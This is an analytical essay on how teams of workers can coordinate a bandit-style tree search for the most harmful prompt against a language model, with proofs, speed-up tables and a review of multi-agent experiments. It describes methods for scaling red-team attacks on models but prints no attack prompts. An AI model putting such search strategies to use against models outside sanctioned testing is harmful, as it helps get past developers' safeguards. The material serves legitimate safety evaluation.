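The proof has six lemmas, and most of them follow from the number of repeats. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for a given cell at depth $h$ is wrong by more than $\nu_1\rho^h$ with probability at most

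$$\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2(h+1)^2|S_h|}$$

Summing the failure probabilities over the cells at that depth cancels $|S_h|$. Summing over all depths then gives at most $\delta$, since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate in the search is within $\nu_1\rho^h$ of its true value (Lemma 1). The rest of the proof assumes this.

If every estimate at depth $h$ is within $\nu_1\rho^h$ of the true score, the team never drops the cell containing the worst prompt. That cell's representative scores at most $\nu_1\rho^h$ below $f^*$, its estimate may be too low by up to $\nu_1\rho^h$, and the highest estimate at that depth may be too high by the same amount. The cell's estimate is therefore at most $3\nu_1\rho^h$ below the highest, which is within the margin for splitting a cell (Lemmas 2 and 3).

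The margin also allows the algorithm to split some worse cells. A split cell's estimate can be up to $3\nu_1\rho^h$ below the highest estimate, the two errors can add up to another $2\nu_1\rho^h$, and the best cell's representative can be up to $\nu_1\rho^h$ below $f^*$. The representative of any split cell therefore scores within $6\nu_1\rho^h$ of $f^*$ (Lemma 4).

P4 limits how many such cells there can be. If $d$ is the near-optimality dimension and $C$ its constant, then at every depth below the root

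$$|S_h| \leq 2C(6\nu_1\rho^{h-1})^{-d}$$

where the 2 is there because each split cell has two children (Lemma 5).

Each worker makes $T_h|S_h|$ queries at depth $h$. Since $T_h$ grows like $\rho^{-2h}/m$ and $|S_h|$ like $\rho^{-dh}$, finishing every level down to depth $H$ takes each worker on the order of $\rho^{-(d+2)H}\ln(n/\delta)/m$ queries. Setting this equal to the budget $n$ and solving for the depth gives

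$$\rho^{H} \approx \left(\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{mn}\right)^{1/(d+2)}$$

up to a constant (Lemma 6). The returned prompt comes from the deepest finished level, so its loss is at most $6\nu_1\rho^H$. This gives Theorem 1: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$f^* - f(x_n) \leq O\left(\left(\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{mn}\right)^{1/(d+2)}\right)$$

With $\delta = 1/n$, the logarithm becomes $\ln n$, up to a constant factor. The team can stop the algorithm at any time, but it must know the budget in advance to set $\delta$ this way.

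The argument uses only the smoothness of $f$ around the worst prompt. It avoids the extra restriction in HOO's proof because the workers always query the same representative of a cell. The drawback, as with HCT, is that the workers repeat prompts.

The workers communicate once per depth, and the depth grows with the logarithm of the total number of queries, so there are $O(\log mn)$ communication rounds. With $\rho = 1/2$, quadrupling the total number of queries adds about one round.

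The messages may be long, because each worker broadcasts one mean per cell. Chen and colleagues put the number of means at $O((mn/\ln n)^{d/(d+2)})$, but their proof uses a lower bound on the final depth where it needs an upper one. When $d > 0$, the result can still be proved by bounding the number of cells the budget allows. When $d = 0$, the formula gives a constant number of means, which cannot be right because every extra level adds at least one. *Federated X-Armed Bandit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives a logarithmic figure for that case, but for Fed-PNE, a later algorithm of the same kind.

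### Two meanings of "m times faster"

Apart from the logarithm, the bound depends on $m$ and $n$ only through their product $mn$. This implies the six-premise argument's conclusion that each of the $m$ workers needs about $1/m$ of the queries a single worker would need for the same loss.

Often, though, the team has a fixed deadline and wants the best prompt it can find by then. Each worker then makes as many queries as a single worker would have made, and the bound on the loss falls by a factor of only $m^{1/(d+2)}$, ignoring logarithms. The table gives this factor.

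| Workers | $d = 0$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 5$ | $d = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Suppose one worker would reach a loss of 0.2 by the deadline. A hundred workers would reach 0.02 if $d = 0$, but only about 0.10 if $d = 5$. Both searches can fairly be called "a hundred times faster", but a developer who heard that might expect a much more thorough test than the second one provides.

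Better coordination can't improve on this speed-up in the worst case. Li and colleagues prove that for some problems, the average cumulative regret per worker falls by at most a factor of order $m^{1/(d+2)}$, even if the workers share every score instantly.

The speed-up in queries over the best single-worker algorithm cannot exceed $m$, because one worker with $mn$ queries could simulate each of the $m$ workers in turn and return the same prompt. Chen and colleagues say that their speed-up is "more than $m$" because they compare their bound, which contains $\ln n$, with the bound for a single worker who makes $mn$ queries, which contains $\ln(mn)$.

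### A worked example

This example uses the dial again, with payout $f(x) = 1 - |x - x^*|$, a yes/no judge, $\delta = 0.05$, and cells of width $2^{-h}$ at depth $h$, each represented by its centre. P3 as stated covers every setting in a cell, so the dial needed $\nu_1 = 1$ before. The proof needs P3 only for the representative, which is at most half a cell's width from any other setting in the cell, so $\nu_1 = \rho = 1/2$ is enough.

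The bound on the loss after finishing depth $h$ is $6\nu_1\rho^h = 3 \times 2^{-h}$. This is 0.1875 at depth 4 and 0.094 at depth 5, so guaranteeing that the loss is below 0.1 requires finishing depth 5.

To count the queries, we need the largest possible number of cells at each depth. The team splits a cell at depth $h$ only if its centre scores within $3 \times 2^{-h}$ of the maximum, which on this curve means within three cell widths of $x^*$. At most seven centres are that close, so the next depth has at most fourteen cells. Depths 0 to 3 are below this limit because the tree has only 1, 2, 4 and 8 cells there.

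A single worker's repeats per cell are

$$2^{2h+1}\ln\left(65.8\,(h+1)^2|S_h|\right)$$

rounded up, where 65.8 is $\pi^2/(3 \times 0.05)$. At depth 5, for example, this is $2048 \times \ln(65.8 \times 36 \times 14)$, or 21,318. For 100 workers, we divide by 100 before rounding up.

| Depth | Cells (at most) | One worker: repeats per cell | One worker: queries | Each of 100 workers: repeats per cell | Each of 100 workers: queries |
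|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 51 | 102 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 249 | 996 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,157 | 9,256 | 12 | 96 |
| 4 | 14 | 5,143 | 72,002 | 52 | 728 |
| 5 | 14 | 21,318 | 298,452 | 214 | 2,996 |
| Total | | | 380,817 | | 3,835 |

One worker needs about 380,000 queries, while each of 100 workers needs about 3,800, a speed-up of 99. The workers share their results six times. More than three-quarters of the queries go to the last level.

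A typical search would use fewer queries. If $x^* = 0.3$ and every estimate were exact, the team would drop the rightmost quarter of the dial at depth 2, because its centre scores 0.425 and the best centre scores 0.925. At depth 3 it would keep three of the six cells. The lists would contain 1, 2, 4, 6, 6 and 8 cells, and the total would be about 197,000 queries. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose here, since almost every answer near the peak is yes and the scores vary much less than the inequality allows for.

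The guarantee is looser than necessary. The factor of 6 applies to every cell that the team splits, but the team returns the cell with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the one for the cell containing $x^*$, so the margin of $3\nu_1\rho^h$ is not needed and the loss is at most $3\nu_1\rho^h$. Depth 4 is then enough, and one worker needs at most 82,365 queries, while each of 100 workers needs at most 839.

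The algorithm progresses in jumps because a level is useful only once it is finished. By the worst-case count, one worker with 1,600 queries finishes depth 2. Four workers with 1,600 queries each also finish only depth 2, so their guarantee is no better. Sixteen workers with the same budget each finish depth 3. The smooth factor of $m^{1/(d+2)}$ describes the trend over many levels, and adding one worker may help more or less than this factor implies.

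### When extra workers add nothing

Every worker has to test every cell at least once, however many workers there are, because the formula for $T_h$ rounds up. The proof of Lemma 6 leaves out the rounding, so its count can fall below one query per worker per cell.

This means that Theorem 1 cannot hold for an unlimited number of workers. If each worker has three queries, they all test 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.75. When $x^* = 0$, the best of these settings has a loss of 0.25 however many workers there are, but according to the theorem, the loss should shrink towards zero as $m$ grows.

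Putting the rounding back adds up to one query per cell to each worker's total. To reach a loss of $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms, each worker needs about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}}{m} + \varepsilon^{-d}$$

queries. More workers shrink only the first term. It falls below the second when $m$ passes $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which is roughly the number of times that the team has to repeat each prompt at the final depth. Beyond this, the workers are replicating queries more often than the noise requires, and the extra replication is duplication.

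In the example, 100 workers are far below this limit. With 464 workers, the number of participants Gray Swan had, each would need 843 queries, and the team would lose under 3% of the ideal speed-up. The limit becomes noticeable with thousands of workers, which is plausible if the workers are programs, or with fewer workers if the target loss is larger. At 21,318 workers, $T_h$ is 1 at every depth and each worker makes 43 queries, so adding more workers gives no further speed-up.

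The problem is much worse when there is little noise to average out. If the same prompt always got the same score, one query per cell would be enough, and a single worker would finish depth 5 in at most 43 queries. A hundred workers following this scheme would each make just as many queries and see the same scores, so there would be no speed-up. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* makes the same point about game programs, where evaluating one position many times in parallel, which it calls leaf parallelisation, helps only if the evaluations are random.

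A red team can get close to this situation by setting the target's temperature to zero and using a fixed rule as the judge. It can also get partway there if the worst prompts succeed almost every time and most others almost never, because a few repeats will then usually separate them. However, the formula for $T_h$ does not take these success rates into account, so the required number of repeats stays the same.

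Li and colleagues noticed the waste at shallow depths, where Fed-PNE also rounds up the number of repeats. Their bound on cumulative regret has a separate term that grows with the number of workers and does not depend on the number of queries. To reduce this waste, their algorithm keeps splitting cells without testing them until a level requires more queries than there are workers. With the repeat counts above and 100,000 workers, it would go straight to depth 5 and test all 32 cells there, so each worker would make 32 queries instead of 43. Every worker still tests every cell. This is necessary in Fed-PNE because each worker has a different function, such as the response to a drug among one hospital's patients, and the aim is to maximise the average of these functions.

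### Dividing the cells

If the workers all face the same target and judge, as P6 requires, they don't need to test the same cells. The team can list every query due at a depth, including the repeats, and divide them evenly among the workers. Each worker gets several cells if there are more cells than workers, and several workers share a cell if there are fewer.

Hillel and colleagues split the pulls evenly, which is a precedent for a finite set of options. In *Communication-Efficient Collaborative Best Arm Identification* (2022), each player pulls only the machines on its own list, and a coordinator decides which machines to eliminate across all the lists.

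If the queries are divided, rounding adds up to one query per level instead of up to one per cell. The next table shows both schemes applied to the example, again for depth 5 with the worst-case number of cells.

| Workers | Same cells: queries each | Same cells: speed-up | Divided cells: queries each | Divided cells: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,835 | 99 | 3,812 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 415 | 918 | 385 | 989 |
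| 10,000 | 71 | 5,364 | 42 | 9,067 |
| 100,000 | 43 | 8,856 | 8 | 47,602 |

The change is hardly worth making for a hundred workers if the scores are noisy, but it is the only source of speed-up if the scores are exact. With exact scores, fourteen workers could finish each level in one step and the whole search in six steps, while a single worker might need 43 steps.

Even then the speed-up would be about seven, and a fifteenth worker would add nothing, because the team must still finish one level before it can choose which cells to split at the next. SequOOL has the same limit. With exact scores and a budget of 10,000 splits, it goes 1,021 levels deep and splits about 7,200 cells, many of them the only cell split at their depth. More workers could not make it more than about seven times faster without changing the order of the search.

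One argument for having every worker test every cell applies when one worker is a person who also judges the results and is unusually lenient. If she tests every cell, she lowers all the estimates by about the same amount, which preserves the ranking, but if she alone tests a cell, her low scores may cause it to be dropped. Splitting each cell's repeat tests among several workers gives some protection without extra queries. This problem does not arise with a single automated judge.

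### Comparison with a fixed grid

The speed-up of $m$ is relative to one worker using the same algorithm. A team could instead use a simpler algorithm that chooses a set of prompts in advance, divides the repeats among the workers, and shares the results once at the end.

On the dial, 15 evenly spaced settings are enough for a loss of 0.1. One of them lies within 1/30 of $x^*$. If every estimate is within 1/30 of the truth, the setting with the highest estimate has a loss of at most 3/30. By Hoeffding's inequality, getting estimates this accurate with the same 5% chance of failure takes 2,879 repeats per setting, or 43,185 queries in total. That is about half the 82,365 that the tree search needs even with the tighter guarantee. Each of 100 workers would make 432 queries.

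The tree search needs fewer queries than the grid when the team wants a smaller loss. For a loss of 0.01, the grid needs 150 settings and about 59 million queries, while the tree search must finish depth 8, which takes at most about 27 million queries. The grid's query count grows like $\varepsilon^{-3}$ because it covers the entire dial at the finest scale. The tree search's grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$ because $d = 0$ and only a bounded number of cells remain candidates.

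If $f$ is smooth but has no helpful shape near its maximum, this advantage can vanish. *Continuum-Armed Bandits* (2020) proves that non-adaptive search achieves the best possible worst-case rate for the loss, with or without noise, over a broad family of smooth functions. The case for coordinating workers level by level therefore depends heavily on P4. If the near-worst prompts are confined to a few regions, sharing results lets the team abandon the others. If they are scattered everywhere, the workers could do about as well by dividing a list of prompts and comparing results at the end.

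### The experiments

Chen and colleagues simulated the algorithm with 1, 4 and 16 workers on two functions of one variable from Valko and colleagues. One was the sine curve, though the formula Chen and colleagues printed gives waves half as high as the original. The other was the garland curve, which has many more local peaks. Each worker made 1,600 queries on the sine curve and 10,000 on the garland curve, so 16 workers made 25,600 and 160,000 in total.

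On both functions, the loss fell as the number of workers rose from one to four to sixteen. Chen and colleagues describe the gap between one and four workers as large. They plot the loss against the number of steps but don't calculate a speed-up from the curves. Both functions have $d = 0$, for which the theory predicts that the loss roughly halves each time the number of workers quadruples. Checking this, or measuring how many queries each team needs to reach a given loss, would have been a sharper test than ranking the three teams.

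The noise is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and truncated it to keep scores between 0 and 1, but they do not explain how. If they truncated the distribution of the score itself, a setting with $f(x) = 0.95$ would have an average score of only about 0.54, which violates P5. The best setting would stay the same, but the differences between settings would shrink about twelvefold. Chen and colleagues also do not say how many runs each curve is based on. Valko and colleagues averaged ten runs on these functions, showed error bars, and tried three levels of noise.

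The simulations did not compare the algorithm with any other. Running HOO, HCT or StoSOO on a single worker would have shown whether searching level by level worsens performance before any speed-up from adding workers, and running sixteen workers on one shared tree with virtual visits would have shown whether searching level by level is necessary. The simulations also left out communication time, on the grounds that there are few rounds.

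Sixteen workers are too few for the rounding to matter beyond the first levels, and in the worked example they achieve a speed-up of 15.98. Chen and colleagues also did not test any function with $d > 0$ or with more than one variable.

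## Communication and duplicated effort

In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, workers share their results after every level of the tree. Under P6, a red team must do the same, and a prompt must have the same harm score whoever sends it. To meet these conditions, people have to stop and report, fast programs have to wait for slow ones, and everyone has to use the same version of the target and the judge. This takes time and effort, so it is useful to know how much of the speed-up remains if workers share less often or never.

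### Sharing once

Hillel and colleagues answered this for a row of slot machines. In their model, $k$ players test the same $n$ machines, and every player must end by naming one whose average payout is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the speed-up over a single player depends on how often they share:

| Communication | Speed-up | With 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
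| Once, at the end | $\sqrt{k}$ | 10 |
| About $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times | $k$ | 100 |

Players who never communicate gain nothing, because each has to solve the whole problem alone. A majority vote at the end doesn't help either, because each player must already have a reasonable chance of being right, which takes about as many pulls as working alone. Dividing the machines among the players before the vote also fails, since one player's small share may contain the two machines that are hardest to tell apart.

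The method that achieves $\sqrt{k}$ uses overlapping shares:

1. Each player picks $6n/\sqrt{k}$ machines at random.
2. The player spends half of the available pulls looking for the best machine in this subset.
3. The player spends the other half on the machine chosen in step 2, even if the choice was easy.
4. All players report their chosen machine and its average payout in step 3.
5. The team ignores any machine named by $\sqrt{k}$ players or fewer. Among the rest, it picks the one with the highest pooled average.

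With 100 players and 1,000 machines, each player tests 600. The best machine is in a given player's subset with probability 0.6. If it is, then with probability at least 1/2 the subset is at most twice as hard to search as expected, in which case the search succeeds with probability at least 2/3. Each player therefore names the best machine with probability at least 0.2, so on average at least 20 players name it. Wrong answers are more scattered, and step 3 gives the team a precise estimate for any machine with many votes. The benefit grows slowly with the number of players, since even with 100 of them, each still has to test more than half of the machines.

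Hillel and colleagues also proved that no method with a single exchange at the end can do much better in general. Suppose one of 10,000 machines pays with probability 0.51, another pays with probability 0.49, and the rest never pay. Ignoring constants, a single player needs about 10,000 pulls to find the two good machines and another 10,000 to tell them apart.

Now let 100 players make $B$ pulls each before their only exchange. A player finds the best machine with probability of at most about $B/10{,}000$ and can't pull it more than $B$ times. On average, the whole team pulls it at most

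$$100 \times \frac{B}{10{,}000} \times B = \frac{B^2}{100}$$

times. This reaches 10,000 only when $B$ is 1,000, so the speed-up is about ten. One more exchange halfway through would remove the problem. The players could find the two good machines with 100 pulls each, tell one another, and compare them with another 100 pulls each.

A red team would rarely need to separate 0.51 from 0.49. If it accepted a loss of 0.02, either prompt would do, and the workers could divide the 10,000 prompts, test each a few times and report once at the end, losing almost no speed. The $\sqrt{k}$ limit applies when good candidates are hard to find and the team also has to rank them precisely.

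It also assumes that a single player could save many pulls by dropping bad machines early. If nearly all the machines are close to the best, few can be dropped early. Hillel and colleagues note that, judged by the worst possible set of payouts, sampling every machine equally is optimal up to logarithmic factors. A team can divide that sampling evenly and share results once, like the workers testing a fixed grid in the previous section.

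### How many rounds are enough

Hillel and colleagues did not know whether a second exchange would improve on $\sqrt{k}$. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, showed that it does when the players have a fixed number of pulls. Up to logarithmic factors, $c$ exchanges are enough for a speed-up of $k^{c/(c+1)}$. With 100 players, the formula gives speed-ups of about 10, 22, 32, 40 and 46 for one to five exchanges.

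About $\ln k$ rounds of communication are enough for a speedup within logarithmic factors of $k$, and every method needs at least the order of $\ln k/\ln\ln k$. In the hard cases, half of the machines pay 1/4 less than the top rate, a quarter pay 1/8 less, an eighth pay 1/16 less, and so on. A player working alone drops the first group after a few pulls of each machine, the second after about four times as many, and continues group by group. Players in a team each see only a fraction of the pulls, so they cannot tell which machines the team could already drop until they share results.

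If the team fixes the accuracy it wants instead of the time it has, about $\ln(1/\Delta)$ rounds are enough, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two best machines. Tao and colleagues proved that this is nearly the minimum. A red team with a deadline may therefore need fewer rounds than one that keeps going until it is confident, especially if its best prompts are almost tied.

Similar results exist for continuous spaces. In Feng, Huang and Wang's *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback* (2021), a single searcher sees scores only when each batch ends, but a team could divide each batch among any number of workers. The algorithm, Batched Lipschitz Narrowing (BLiN), tests every surviving cube equally often in each batch, drops those that score well below the best, and splits the rest.

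Halving the sides of the cubes after each batch, much as Chen and colleagues' workers go down one level at a time, takes about $\log T$ batches for $T$ queries. A schedule that makes larger jumps at the start needs only about $\log\log T$ batches to achieve the same rate of cumulative regret, up to logarithmic factors. In base 2, $\log\log T$ is about 4 for 80,000 queries and about 5 for ten billion. Feng and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $\log\log T$ batches to achieve the optimal rate.

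In practice, the reduction in communication can be small. The two-dimensional experiment with 80,000 queries took four rounds of communication, with cubes of side 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. After rounding, the improved schedule was the halving schedule without its first two levels.

The number of batches that is enough for cumulative regret is also enough for loss, because a worker can return one of the queried prompts at random, as in the guarantee for HOO. The minimum number of batches required for cumulative regret does not apply to loss, because one exchange at the end can be enough, as the comparison with a fixed grid showed.

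P6 therefore requires more communication than some searches need, although the full requirement is modest. The worked example in the previous section needed six exchanges for about 380,000 queries. Programs and most human teams could easily manage that.

### Workers with different functions

Sharing is less useful when a prompt's harm score depends on which worker sends it, as can happen when workers attack different versions of a model or use different judges. Li and colleagues' Fed-PNE algorithm allows for such differences and maximises the average of the workers' functions.

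Its workers send a central server their mean score for each cell, but never the individual scores. Two companies that could not exchange transcripts might still be able to search together this way. With $d = 2$ and 10,000 queries per worker, each worker sends on the order of 100 numbers, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of all 10,000 scores.

But maximizing the average is a poor goal for red-teaming. Suppose ten workers attack ten versions of a model. One prompt has a harm score of 0.9 on one version and 0 on the other nine, so its average is 0.09. Another scores 0.2 on every version. Fed-PNE would select the second prompt, but a developer about to release the vulnerable version would need to know about the first. Li and colleagues also assume smoothness only for the average, so their theorem gives no guarantee about the worst prompt for any one version.

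*Personalized Federated X-armed Bandit* (2023) instead has each worker look for the maximum of its own function. If the functions are similar and share most of their good regions, the average cumulative regret per worker still falls by a factor of about $m^{1/(d+2)}$. If they differ, communication helps only at first, and the workers finish their searches separately. A red team testing several models could share the early, coarse levels of the tree this way, but it could not count on a speed-up of $m$ for each model.

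### Replication and duplication

When two workers send the same prompt to the same target, the second query is useful replication if the team needs another score to average out the noise, and wasteful duplication otherwise. Three simple cases show when sharing information helps a team avoid duplication.

When the harm score is noisy, estimating it for one prompt to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 queries by Hoeffding's inequality. If 100 workers send the prompt eight times each, 738 of the 800 queries are replication and 62 are duplication. Chen and colleagues' rule for $T_h$ sets the required number of queries at each depth.

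The workers lose little if they repeat prompts by chance instead of by plan. Suppose 1,000 prompts each require 738 queries, and the workers choose prompts at random until they have made 738,000 queries in total. The number of queries per prompt will have a standard deviation of about 27, so only a few prompts will fall more than 10% short of 738.

The team loses much more by continuing to test prompts it could have dropped. If 900 of the prompts are harmless enough to drop after 50 queries each, workers who share results at that point need only 118,800 queries in total. Sharing cuts the work by a factor of six here, mainly because the workers learn which prompts they can stop testing.

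With a noiseless score, one query settles a prompt and every repeat is duplication. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, calculated exactly what it costs not to communicate in such a search. An adversary hides a treasure in one of an endless row of boxes, and a single searcher opens them in order. If $k$ searchers can coordinate, they divide the boxes and finish $k$ times faster. If they can't, they run the same program with different random choices, and the best possible speed-up is

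$$\frac{k}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

In the very short program that achieves this, each searcher picks at random from the first $k+1$ boxes for the first two steps. For the next two steps, it picks from the first $2(k+1)$ boxes, then from the first $3(k+1)$, and so on. Each searcher skips boxes it has already opened, but does not know which boxes the others have opened.

*Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2016) shows that the best speed-up with $k$ searchers rises to $k(k+1)/(3k-1)$ when the treasure is placed at random instead of by an adversary. *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2017) covers $M$ boxes that are equally likely to hold the treasure. Each searcher should then open a random box it hasn't tried. This takes about $M/(k+1)$ steps on average, compared with $M/2$ for one searcher, so the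 speed-up is about $(k+1)/2$.

| Searchers | Adversary hides treasure | Random position in ordered list | All boxes equally likely | Full coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 33.8 | 50.5 | 100 |

For large teams, lack of communication makes the search two to four times slower. Fraigniaud and colleagues argue that this slowdown can be worth accepting because a coordinated search is fragile. If one searcher crashes after the team has divided the boxes, nobody may ever open the box with the treasure. The same can happen if one searcher's list contains one extra box, because this shifts the position of every later box. Searchers working independently have neither problem. A red team could protect a coordinated search by checking that every worker returned its results and reassigning any missing prompts.

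In the last case, the harmful region is tiny and workers can find it only by chance, because every prompt outside it scores zero and gives no information about where it is. Suppose one prompt in a million is harmful and always succeeds. A worker who samples prompts at random needs a million queries on average to find one. A hundred workers sampling independently need about 10,000 queries each before one of them finds it. This is a speed-up of 99.995 with no communication during the search.

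This is consistent with the 50.5 in the table because the single searcher there never opens the same box twice, which helps a great deal when there is only one treasure. If exactly one of a million prompts is harmful, a worker who keeps a list of the prompts already tried needs about 500,000 queries on average, while a worker who samples at random and may repeat prompts needs a million. With ten harmful prompts, the averages are about 91,000 and 100,000. With 1,000, they are 999 and 1,000. Dividing the prompts perfectly among workers would therefore save the team almost no queries when harmful prompts are rare but numerous.

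Nearly all harmful prompts have paraphrases, so each of the target's weak spots probably contains many prompts. Until the first success, a worker has only failures to report, and here these do not help the others choose where to look. After a success, sharing becomes valuable because the others can replicate it and search nearby. Hillel and colleagues' result that silent players gain nothing does not apply to the initial search, since only one worker has to succeed and a harmful response is easy to recognise.

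The almost 100-fold speed-up depends on the workers making independent choices. If they all sampled the same prompts in the same order, they would be no faster than one worker.

### Giving each worker a region

A team can also avoid duplication by giving each worker a separate region. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) studies how $N$ players, such as radios looking for free frequencies, could do this without communicating. If two players enter the same cell at once, both receive a reward of zero and learn nothing.

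The players first test the centres of random cells and discard the cells that look worst. They then test a fine grid of points inside each remaining cell and select the $N$ cells with the highest estimated maxima. They divide these cells among themselves using a procedure called Musical Chairs. In each round, every player without a cell tries one of the $N$ cells at random and keeps it if nobody else is there. With 100 players, about 37 get a cell in the first round, but the last player needs another 100 rounds on average to find the one empty cell. The expected total time grows only in proportion to $N$. Once a player has a cell, it searches that cell alone.

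This protocol solves a problem that red teams rarely have, because two workers who send similar prompts to a language model normally both receive useful scores. It also aims to maximise the sum of the rewards from $N$ separate cells, which would suit a team that wanted many different failures. If the team wants the single worst prompt, only one worker ends up in the right cell, and the others can't help with the replication there. Chakraborty and colleagues accordingly prove the single-player rate for each player, with no learning speed-up from the size of the team.

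They also warn that the centre of a cell can be a poor guide to its maximum. A cell might have a harm score of 0.3 at its centre and 0.9 at a narrow peak near its edge, while its neighbour scores 0.5 throughout. Ranking the cells by their centres would put them in the wrong order. (The formula they print as an example doesn't have this effect if the peak is small, as they specify, because the second cell still has the higher maximum.)

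The workers in Chen and colleagues' method, who test one representative prompt in each cell, face the same danger if they set $\nu_1$ too low. They can then drop the cell that contains the peak, and replication will not correct the mistake because it only helps the workers agree on a precise score for the wrong prompt.

The finer grid used by Chakraborty and colleagues would help, but it still requires a known limit on how quickly $f$ can change between grid points. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the dimension.

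If nobody knows how quickly $f$ can change, the workers might each estimate it from their own scores and end up with different cells. *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (Parada, Zhao and Chang, 2026) examines this problem for players who cannot communicate after the search begins. Rounding the estimates does not guarantee that the players agree. If the true value is close to 3, one player may estimate 2.98 and another 3.02, which round down to 2 and 3. More data will not reliably fix this, because the estimates can still fall on either side of 3.

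In their solution, the players agree beforehand on a random number to add before rounding, so their values are unlikely to fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Players who all see the same rewards, or who can see one another's actions, can agree without it. A red team can more easily have one worker choose the constants and send them to everyone else in one short message, so there is little reason to avoid communication altogether.

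### What AI agents do

Most of these theorems concern workers who follow an assigned procedure, but AI agents often choose their own tasks. Several experiments from 2026 show how agents divide the work.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Forty-five agents received the same instructions, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned parts of the code without a forum. The main results are for the model Claude Mythos Preview:

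| | Independent agents | Coordinating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word pieces) used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | 3.2 | About 5 |

The coordinating agents seem about three times as productive as the independent ones, but roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Anthropic judges the two approaches comparable when counting only core code. The figure of about 5 is rough because it divides half of the 266 flaws by all the tokens, including those the agents spent outside core code.

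Much of the advantage may therefore have come from the freedom to choose where to search. The forum may have helped too, as the agents built tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Separating the two effects would have required a third group of 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. But those 12 were more than half of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. The coordinating agents also kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that they were not close to running out. This resembles the search for rare but numerous harmful prompts, where workers seldom duplicate one another's work and sharing therefore prevents little wasted effort.

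In other tests in the same report, agents made nearly identical choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. This means at least 35% of all pairs of agents chose the same name, even though the set of possible names was almost unlimited. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When agents could build anything impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program for rendering images) or a compiler that could compile itself. These agents could communicate throughout, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

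Copies of one model are therefore poor substitutes for independent random searchers, because different random choices do not help much when the model puts most of its probability on a few options. A red team can give its workers different instructions or starting points, use several models, or assign the prompts centrally. Chen and colleagues' algorithm uses central assignment. Because its tree determines every query, identical workers do no harm, and P6 even requires them to be interchangeable.

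### Locks, logs and assignments

A common way to prevent duplication is to let a worker lock a task while working on it. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) simulated up to 32 agents choosing from a shared pool of tasks. One group had no coordination, a second had locks, and a third had locks plus a shared record of finished tasks. The agents were simple programs, not language models.

| 32 simulated agents | Finished work that repeated a finished task | Distinct tasks finished per round |
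|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared record | 0% | 8.00 |

Locks alone help only a little because they stop two agents from doing the same task at the same time but don't stop one from repeating it later. To avoid that, an agent also has to know that another agent has already finished the task. The exact percentages depend on the size of the simulated pool, and Sarkar expects them to differ for real agents.

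When prompt scores are noisy, the log should store each prompt's query count, its mean score, and the number of queries still required. Workers could then repeat a prompt until no more queries are required and move on. A log that only marked tasks as "finished" would stop them from resending a prompt after the first query, when it might need hundreds more.

Language-model agents do not always follow such records. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that were rewriting a software library. Both added the same feature to the same version of the code and received the same score. They then overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

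In Zhang and colleagues' system, an "Advisor" model reads a summary of all results and assigns an experiment to each worker. They tested removing these assignments on two tasks, from two saved starting points per task, with three runs each. Average progress fell in all four cases, by between 10.5% and 84.2%. The Advisor used only about 0.2% to 0.5% of the tokens in the runs they analysed.

But progress fell again when sharing increased to the point that every worker could read the full history and all the other workers' current solutions. In one full run on a code-optimisation task, the final program took 1,336 processor cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 for the normal system (fewer is better). In bandit theory, extra information can't hurt a worker who is free to ignore it, but language models can do worse when their input contains a lot of material they don't need.

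Anthropic found a related problem in group discussions. Groups of four agents chose between two options, with some of the decisive facts known to only one agent. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups using the other models tested. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Chen and colleagues' workers avoid this risk because they exchange mean scores and apply a fixed rule, with no discussion. A red team using language models would benefit from copying that part of the algorithm, even without using the tree.

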